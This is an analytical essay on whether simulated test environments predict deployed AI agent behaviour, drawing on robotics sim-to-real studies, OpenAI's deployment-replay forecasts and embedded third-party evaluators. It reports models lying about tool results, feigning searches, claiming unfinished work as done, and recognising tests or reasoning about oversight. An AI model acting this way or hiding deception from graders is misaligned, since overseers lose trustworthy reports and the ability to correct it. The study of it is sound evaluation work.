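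The choice of real data matters just as much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. Whether similarity is measured with word counts or an embedding, the benchmark requests are more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This doesn't establish that the benchmarks have low fidelity, because they are meant to represent attackers' requests, and the paper acknowledges that they could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

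### When the agent changes what it meets

All these measures treat inputs as independent of the agent's behavior, but an agent influences most of its inputs. If it refuses a refund, for example, the customer may reply angrily.

Suppose the retailer replaces its agent with a newer model. Customers' first messages have the same mix as before, so their distance from the old logs is close to zero. But the new model asks fewer questions before it acts, so it reaches situations that are rare in the old logs. Those logs are still good evidence about first messages, but they become less reliable with each later turn.

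The retailer would learn more by letting the new model act in the test environment and comparing its results there with its results in the supervised pilot than by reweighting logged conversations. Reweighting would give each whole conversation a weight based on how likely the new model was to take the same actions, relative to the old model, and these weights quickly become extreme. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions in a conversation, that conversation gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A few such conversations would dominate the estimate, and the effective sample size would shrink sharply. The logs would also contain nothing about actions that the old model never took.

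### Comparing results instead

Roboticists have the most experience of comparing results, because they can run the same control programs in a simulator and on a real robot. Their usual measure is the *Pearson correlation*. If program *i* scores *x*ᵢ in simulation and *y*ᵢ in reality, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)/√(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores is 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The Spearman correlation, which banks use for their risk models, compares only the rankings.

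Neither measure reflects how much a ranking error matters. Suppose three versions of the retailer's agent solve 90%, 88% and 60% of real customers' problems. One simulator swaps the top two, and another swaps the bottom two. Both have a Spearman correlation of 0.5, although the second error is far more serious. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes for robots, reports a third measure, *mean maximum rank violation*. For each program, it looks at the other programs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to that one, and takes the largest real difference in performance. It then averages these differences across all the programs. The first simulator scores (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.3 percentage points and the second (0 + 28 + 28)/3 = 18.7.

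A simulator can also rank every program correctly but overestimate or underestimate their success rates. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which simulates a surgical robot, therefore reports the *mean bias error*, the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. This error matters more than correlation to a regulator that uses a fixed limit.

Some recent simulators have ranked robot-control programs very well. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network in place of the physical world. Its scores for eight programs had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials, and the evaluation took only 100 hours on one type of advanced chip. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, but programs scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and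 colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulator Google used for its Gemini robots underestimated success instead. A regulator therefore can't apply one standard correction to every simulator.

Ranking several programs is also easier than predicting how often one of them will fail. Li and colleagues describe a system called ReSkill, whose programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. The failure rate rose from 10% in simulation to 22.5% in the real trials, an error factor of 2.25, even though the success counts look fairly close.

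A simulator whose results correlate well with real results in one study may not do so in another. Li and colleagues note that the creators of SIMPLER, a widely used simulator, reported a strong correlation with real results. When *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested SIMPLER with five newer programs, its average Spearman correlation was 0.40. The best of the three simulators in that study averaged 0.70. With only five programs, a random ranking would reach 0.70 in a single comparison about 12% of the time.

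The same study raised the best simulator's average to 0.875 by first training the programs briefly on data from the simulator. This may help a developer choose between programs, but a regulator should be wary of it because a firm that adapts its agent to the test environment is no longer testing the agent it plans to release.

Correlation also depends on how varied the tasks are. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, calculates correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. If some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality, pooling them can produce a high correlation even when the simulator can't rank the methods on any one task. *H2RBench* partly guards against this by also checking the order of the methods within each task.

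Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found a striking case of this problem while trying to save on real trials. Their method runs a robot arm on a small number of tasks both in reality and in simulation, then runs many more tasks only in simulation:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

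The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so even a biased simulator can give a sound estimate. The simulator's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the individual paired trials. In one experiment, the paired scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials, 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials. Beyond a certain point, further simulations hardly helped, because the remaining uncertainty came from the paired trials.

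In a second experiment, a robot picked up objects from four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out the fourth position, which was the hardest, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation added nothing. The simulator could distinguish the hard position from the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which trials from the easy positions would fail.

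Most of the retailer's conversations are like those easy positions, because the agent nearly always handles them correctly. If wrongful changes occur in 8.1 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 paired conversations would have a 44% chance of containing no real ones. The retailer would have to test whether its simulator predicts a more common error, such as the agent changing an account without confirming who the customer is. It would then need a reason to believe that predicting skipped identity checks means the simulator also predicts wrongful changes.

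### What a rule could ask of a distance

A distance is most useful as a warning that simulated and real conversations are diverging. A regulator could require the retailer to run the classifier test every month on simulated conversations and recent real ones, and to investigate whenever accuracy rises noticeably. The monthly change is more informative than the accuracy itself because harmless differences, such as the missing spelling mistakes, will always be there. Staff would read the real conversations that the classifier identifies most easily and decide whether the difference could affect the agent's mistakes.

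A rule could also require reweighting wherever the firm knows the mix of cases in deployment. The retailer would report the mistakes in each group, the reweighted rate, its interval and the effective sample size. It should choose the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise it might merge disputed refunds with routine ones, and the expected rate would go back to 4.

A small distance between test and deployment should not be grounds for a pass. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues depends on a term that the firm can't observe, and a distance used as a pass mark would be easy to game. A developer could train its simulated customers to make spelling mistakes and use impatient phrases until a classifier could no longer tell them from real ones, without making them any more likely to lie about a parcel. The Basel Committee attaches consequences to a distance between distributions, but it compares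 two sets of daily profits and losses, not inputs. The equivalent for AI is to compare the rate of mistakes in a test with the rate after release, as OpenAI has begun to do.

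## Can a test environment predict what happens after release?

The retailer's rate of 4 wrongful account changes per 100,000 simulated conversations is, in effect, a forecast of what its agent will do with real customers. After release, the firm can check how accurate that forecast was. A regulator could then judge the firm's next test by how well its earlier tests predicted real behavior, much as bank supervisors backtest risk models.

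OpenAI's June 2026 study of this idea seems to be the most detailed public attempt to apply it to language models. Most of its forecasts were fairly close. But for the one model whose results the researchers hadn't yet seen, all the large errors were underestimates.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method with five steps:

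1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count the known kinds, using another language model as a grader, and freeze the rates as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare.

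At the retailer, a customer might have sent two messages about a missing parcel and then asked for a refund. The test would keep the conversation through that request, including the old agent's answers, and let the new agent reply. Because these openings come from real conversations, they include odd cases a tester might not think of, such as two relatives with the same name at one address.

OpenAI's researchers used about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data. They studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, separately, so the main results cover ordinary chats better than they cover agents.

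The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims by the model that it had finished work. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before looking at what had happened.

### How close were the forecasts?

These are the results for six of the behaviours, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error factor |
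|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

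Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5 across its forecasts, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between 60 predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. A high correlation is easier to get here because some of these behaviours are over 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that copies the rates from GPT-5.2.

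Before seeing the results, the researchers had committed to testing the simulation against this no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right:

score = −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*))/*N*

Here *p* is the predicted rate and *K* is the number of replies, out of *N*, that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. The simulation scored lower than a forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the statistical test did not support the claim that the simulation predicts better (p-value 0.66).

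The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been excluded. The score gives most weight to common behaviours, and the gap between the two forecasts for fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much as the gap for extremism. A regulator that cares more about extremism would need to choose its own weights.

In OpenAI's comparison, the simulation was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common than a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The company already uses those prompts in launch decisions. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a behaviour covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Only four of these cases involved GPT-5.4, but the simulation was right about all four and the prompts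 about two.

Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. A test that every model passes can't show which model is worse, even if the models differ in real use.

The direction of the errors may matter most to a regulator. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low. The retailer's agent would reach its limit if its real rate were 2.5 times the forecast. That margin would have been too small for four of the 20 behaviours forecast for GPT-5.4.

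### Forecasts that changed after the release

The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods, both of which had made the simulation look better. One was a typing error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

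*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports how these changes affected the comparison with the difficult prompts:

| Version | Behaviours for which the simulation scored better | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, before seeing the results | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The researchers disclosed all of this and warn against treating the final result as confirmation of their hypothesis. Only the March forecasts could have helped a regulator decide whether to allow a release, because the others didn't exist yet. The March forecasts beat the difficult prompts on most behaviours, but luck could plausibly explain this.

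### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the test environment doesn't work like the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations:

forecast/real rate = (rate on old openings/rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings/real rate)

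The first fraction on the right measures the effect of the input mix, since only the openings change. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the mix of openings stay the same. If the first is 2 and the second is ½, the two effects cancel and the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. If it had been perfect, the largest error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect these errors arose because they generated the test replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed the mismatch.

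A regulator could require this comparison at little burden to the retailer. Before testing a new agent, the retailer would run its current agent in the test environment, using the openings of recent conversations, and check whether the agent makes mistakes at the rate already known from real use. This puts no customers at risk. If the rates don't match, the retailer has little reason to trust the environment's forecast for the new agent. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the new agent may rely on a tool that the old one rarely used.

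The mix of inputs still matters. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers conclude that recent conversations probably make better openings than conversations sampled from a long period. A regulator should also avoid setting a tolerance tighter than the normal variation over a few weeks, because even a perfect simulation would often fail it.

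### Coding agents and their tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one task. Letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with Codex. They gave the imitator four aids:

- the tool results from the original session
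- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where the imitator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services.

Another model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to choose the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs when the imitator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when the imitator had all four. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

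That doesn't establish that the simulated tools were perfect, because the imitator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, and a different judge might spot clues that this one missed. The rates of misbehaviour are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 worked with the simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about" within the margin of error. The company also predicted rates for GPT-5.5 before deploying it internally, but the study doesn't compare those predictions with the actual rates.

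### Could the model recognise the replay?

The researchers also checked whether their simulation looked like a test to a model. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was a test or a real conversation. It labelled 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The clues in traditional tests were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

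A model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about tests while it works. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how others would judge or oversee it. These signs appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 62% to 76% of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating. Replaying real openings therefore seems to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test, at least for ordinary chats.

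### Judging an environment by its record

The study suggests that a regulator could define a test environment as faithful enough, for a given behaviour and kind of use, if its past forecasts have stayed within a stated error factor. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether simulated customers make enough spelling mistakes, because a shortage that mattered would make the forecasts wrong.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticises AI companies for not making standardised safety claims that others can verify or falsify. A dated forecast is such a claim. If the retailer predicts 4 wrongful changes per 100,000 conversations and the real rate is 9, everyone can see that the forecast was wrong and by how much.

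A record can also reveal a steady bias that the firm could correct. In OpenAI's study, the forecasts for harassment were too low by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.1, 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the next harassment forecast by 1.8 would be reasonable. For sexual content, the forecasts were too high by a factor of 1.2, then too low by factors of 2.3 and 1.2, so no fixed correction would have worked.

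A firm could easily build an impressive record by predicting behaviours that never change. A regulator should therefore compare each forecast with a forecast of no change, as OpenAI did. The firm would also have to register every forecast before the release decision and report the result, so that it couldn't leave out the forecasts that failed.

If a forecast is alarming, the firm will probably change the model or cancel the release, and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. Even a complete record will therefore consist mostly of reassuring forecasts. Regulators can use it to estimate how often a test environment misses failures, but it will be much less useful for estimating the rate of false alarms.

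OpenAI has used the method to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform deployment decisions. No other laboratory seems to have published a replication or a similar record, so the evidence comes from one company's models. The only forecasts made without knowledge of the results were for a single release.

### Where a record is little help

A firm releasing its first agent has no record, and an experienced firm has a similar problem when it gives an agent new abilities. Suppose the retailer's old chatbot could only answer questions, and the new agent can also issue refunds. The old conversations include people asking for refunds, but nobody had a reason to trick a chatbot that couldn't pay them. OpenAI's researchers warn that their results don't show that the method would cope with sudden changes in a model's abilities. When an agent gets new tools or permissions, a regulator should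 give the old record much less weight and ask for a supervised pilot to start a new record.

Rare failures are another problem. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that the search would catch anything that occurred at least 10 times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. If there were up to 10 such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

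The search could therefore rule out new behaviours only down to a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would occur over 28,000 times in a billion replies. The assumption about the search is also largely untested. The researchers showed in retrospect that their method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

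OpenAI doesn't expect the forecasting method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably be missing from a simulation of a million, and a long record of accurate forecasts about rude replies would be almost no evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then reweighting the result, but this can't help if the old conversations don't include the kind of situation that causes the catastrophe.

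A firm can also have a good forecasting record despite a bad grader. Suppose the retailer's grader detects only half of all wrongful account changes. If the true rate is 8 per 100,000 both in the test and after release, the firm will predict 4 and then observe 4. The forecast will look perfect because the grader missed half the changes both times. To catch this, the firm needs evidence that doesn't come from the grader, such as customer complaints or staff reviews of a sample of conversations.

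This problem is harder to solve for deception because a deceived customer may not complain. OpenAI's graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. If that reasoning reveals less in future models, the measured rates of deception could fall both in the test and in real use even as the models become less honest.

### Who can check the record?

Outsiders can run a rough version of the simulation without a company's data. The researchers tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between volunteers and older OpenAI models. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time.

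That is useful for a first look but would be a weak basis for a licence. WildChat also has no equivalent of the retailer's refund tool, and the researchers say public data for agents would need separate validation.

To check a company's own record, an outside assessor would need to confirm when the company froze its forecasts, draw a fresh sample of real conversations after release, and grade them independently. A public registry can establish the date, as it did for OpenAI's study. Sampling and grading require access to private conversations and, for some behaviours, the model's reasoning.

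Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives some of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

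The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An assessor with only the public report would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic's judgement.

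However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help Anthropic's competitors. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved four companies, lost nothing important to its conclusions through redaction, apart from a few exceptions that the report notes.

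Secrecy should be less of an obstacle for forecast records, because knowing how often a company's chatbot invents facts is probably not valuable to competitors in the way that knowing the speed of its research is. OpenAI has already published such rates for 20 behaviours. Users' privacy is a better reason to keep the conversations themselves confidential, but an assessor working inside the company could read a sample without publishing it.

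In November 2026, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, including during use inside OpenAI. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work.

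A forecast for the public release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. If so, the company would need a separate forecast for internal use, like the one OpenAI made for GPT-5.5.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to a check on test fidelity. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Its staff can read the reasoning of a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier tests. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce.

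Transluce says that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

Critics doubt that such arrangements amount to oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but notes that the access falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies choose their own assessors and had sought significant control over what those assessors could publish.

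*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) goes further, arguing that METR has too few staff, that they are too close to Anthropic's employees, with whom some of them have strong social ties, and that METR has no authority Anthropic can't take away. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in November is some evidence of independence, but the criticism about authority still holds. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank supervisor can forbid a model that fails its backtest.

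Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors concentrate on verifying or falsifying developers' specific safety claims. Forecast records would suit this approach well, and a regulator could require companies to open them to an assessor chosen by the regulator. The regulator would also need to change the rules on when assessors can publish. Under its current agreement, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would cover every model before its release, which is when a regulator would have to decide whether to trust the forecast.

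## How much of the deployment must the tests cover?

A forecasting record is evidence only about the kinds of situation that came up in the tests, so the retailer's regulator also needs to know what the tests left out. *Coverage* is the share of the operating envelope that the tests reach. To measure it, the retailer has to divide the envelope into conditions it can count, and the figure depends heavily on how it divides them. If it lists 40 kinds of request and tests 30, its coverage is 75%. If it divides the same requests into 400 kinds and the same tests reach 120, its coverage is 30%.

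### Dividing up the operating envelope

Carmakers can start from ISO 34503, an international standard that describes a vehicle's operating envelope under three headings: scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as other road users and the vehicle's own speed).

UN Regulation No. 185 also distinguishes situations by what, if anything, goes wrong in them. As Foretellix explains, a *nominal* situation is normal driving. In a *critical* situation, the vehicle must act promptly to avoid a crash or make it less severe. In a *failure* situation, a fault such as a broken sensor compromises the vehicle's ability to drive.

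AI agents have no standard list of this kind. The retailer might use ten factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Task | late parcel, refund, account change, complaint |
| Customer | new, regular, confused, impatient |
| Language | English, Polish, Urdu, a mixture |
| Main tool | parcel tracker, refund tool, account database, none |
| Permission | read only, change accounts, issue refunds, both |
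| Fault | none, slow answer, no answer, wrong record |
| Hostile input | none, lie about a parcel, impersonation, instructions hidden in a file |
| Length | 1–2 messages, 3–10, 11–30, more than 30 |
| Amount at stake | none, up to £50, £50–£200, over £200 |
| Account | single, joint, closed, same name as a relative at the same address |

Most real conversations would be nominal, meaning they have no fault and no hostile input. An impersonator creates a critical situation, and a database that returns the wrong record creates a failure situation.

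Broad categories keep a list of test scenarios manageable. DGITM (2025), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, describes driving scenarios very generally so that a finite list can cover as much as possible. But a broad category can count as covered after very little testing, as "a pedestrian crosses the road" would after a single test with an adult crossing in daylight.

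The list can also be incomplete. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measures coverage as a share of the agent's documented behaviours. This stops testers from counting only what they happened to test, but a company's documents mostly describe what an agent should do, so they omit many of the ways it can go wrong. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) instead uses a language model to list unsafe patterns of tool calls, varying the user's role, the business and the number of calls, and then to turn each pattern into a test. The retailer's regulator could compare such a list with the firm's own tests and ask about any pattern the tests missed.

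### The coverage clauses of Regulation No. 185

Under the draft UN regulation, the manufacturer decides how to measure coverage. In the clauses Foretellix quotes, the manufacturer must describe how it identifies and selects scenarios, and explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to judge its coverage of the operating envelope reasonable. The tests must include conditions at and beyond the envelope's boundaries.

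Assessors judge the virtual, track and road tests together, so a manufacturer whose test track never gets snow could cover snow in simulation, provided its simulator is credible for snow.

The manufacturer can measure coverage both by the scenarios it tests and by the abilities the vehicle demonstrates in them, and the two measures can differ. Suppose a cyclist swerves towards the hospital shuttle in a test, but the shuttle has already stopped for a parked van. The test has covered the scenario without showing that the shuttle can avoid a cyclist.

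None of the clauses Foretellix quotes rules out miles driven as evidence, although Foretellix concludes that they don't count. The clauses also contain no number, so the assessor has to decide what is "reasonable". Assessors may also find the text hard to apply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK listed inconsistencies in it in September 2026, including requirements with no matching provision for assessing them.

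Aviation has a similar problem. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that a machine-learning system has no safety gaps in its operating envelope. EASA suggests dividing the range of each factor into intervals so that engineers can check every combination of intervals. But *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) points out that EASA's guidance doesn't specify how to quantify completeness or which metrics are adequate.

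To be more specific, a regulator could borrow the format for coverage goals in ASAM's *7.5 Coverage*, part of a vehicle-industry standard for describing scenarios. Each goal specifies which scenario to test, in which variants and how many times. In ASAM's example, another vehicle cuts in and slows down. The tests must include cut-ins from the left and the right by every kind of vehicle, with at least 50 trials of each combination. For the retailer, a goal might be 50 refund requests in each language, both with a normal database and with a slow one.

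### Covering pairs of conditions

The retailer's ten factors have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Even one test of each would take five times as many conversations as the firm has run, and 50 tests of each would take 52 million.

*Combinatorial testing* reduces this number by covering every combination of values for any two or three factors, rather than for all ten. There are 45 ways to choose two factors and 16 ways to combine their values, which makes 45 × 16 = 720 pairs. For three factors, there are 120 × 64 = 7,680 triples. Each conversation has a value for every factor, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples at once. A few dozen well-chosen conversations can therefore cover all the pairs, and one or two hundred can cover all the triples.

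The main evidence for this shortcut comes from research led by NIST. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions had to occur together to cause real software failures. In medical devices, 66% of failures needed only one condition and 97% needed at most two. In a web browser, 29% needed only one, 76% at most two and 95% at most three. None of the failures studied needed more than six.

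These results come from ordinary software, where a combination of conditions that causes a failure once usually causes it every time. An agent may fail on the same combination only occasionally. If it fails in 1% of conversations with that combination, 50 trials have only a 39% chance of revealing the problem.

Combinatorial testing suits tools, permissions and faults because each has a limited number of values that matter. When a factor is a quantity, testers can add cases at its limits. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes starting with tests at the boundaries of each range, then adding enough tests to cover pairs or triples of the influential factors. For the retailer, the boundary tests would include refunds of £200 and £200.01.

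Listing conditions to test works much less well for free text, because two messages in the same category can have very different effects. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword each of a set of harmful questions in 25 ways. Phi-4, a small open model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". Any sensible list of conditions would have put these two questions in the same category.

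### Tools that the tests never reach

Tool coverage is the easiest kind to calculate. If an agent has ten tools and the tests lead it to use three, the coverage is 0.30. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines the measure this way but notes that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. The retailer could therefore cover its refund tool by refunding £1 to one polite customer.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) has a more demanding definition of coverage for systems of several agents working together. The tests should reach every agent, every tool each agent may use, every tool it must not use and every route by which one agent can hand work to another. In the paper's benchmarks, 49 agents and 47 tools produced 403 items to cover. The forbidden tools are easy to forget, because a test must give the agent a reason to use one; otherwise, the fact that the agent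 didn't use it shows nothing.

Existing tests seem to miss a lot. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the decisions that the ordinary software around an agent's model makes based on the model's behaviour, such as whether to try again after an error. A decision was fully covered if the tests had produced every possible outcome. The tests fully covered only 9 of the 51 decisions about recovering from errors and 14 of the 98 about coordinating the agent's work. They never reached 62 of those 98. Rules that block forbidden actions had the highest coverage, with 15 of 30 fully covered.

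A test can also cover one of the agent's decisions without detecting that the agent got it wrong. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* checks for this by planting faults in agents and counting how many the tests catch. A regulator could ask an assessor to do the same with the retailer's agent, for example by removing its identity check. If the firm's tests still passed, their high coverage would give little assurance that they catch errors.

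### How many clean conversations are enough?

Even complete coverage doesn't show how often an agent fails. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that coverage alone can't establish confidence in a performance estimate. To estimate the failure rate with confidence, the retailer needs enough test conversations, in the same mix as in deployment.

If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

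(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that wrongful account changes occur in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 conversations, the retailer needs 3/0.0001 = 30,000 conversations without one. The retailer needs about 47,000 conversations if one wrongful change occurs and about 63,000 if two occur.

The 30,000 conversations give a limit for the average over the whole mix. If only 1% are in Urdu, the firm has 300 Urdu conversations, and a clean result for those rules out only rates above 1%. To get 30,000 for each of the 720 pairs of conditions, the firm would need at least 480,000 conversations, because each pair can appear in at most a sixteenth of an evenly balanced set. That set would also contain far more faults and impostors than real use, so the firm would have to reweight the results to estimate the overall rate.

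### Situations that nobody has seen yet

A list of conditions includes only what someone thought of. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind that hasn't appeared before:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once/number of cases

Suppose the retailer sorts 1,000 real conversations by situation and finds 600 about late parcels, 250 about refunds, 100 about addresses, 20 about passwords, and 30 that are each the only one of their kind. The estimate is 30/1,000, or 3%, because if one conversation were removed at random, there would be a 3% chance that none of the other 999 involved the same situation.

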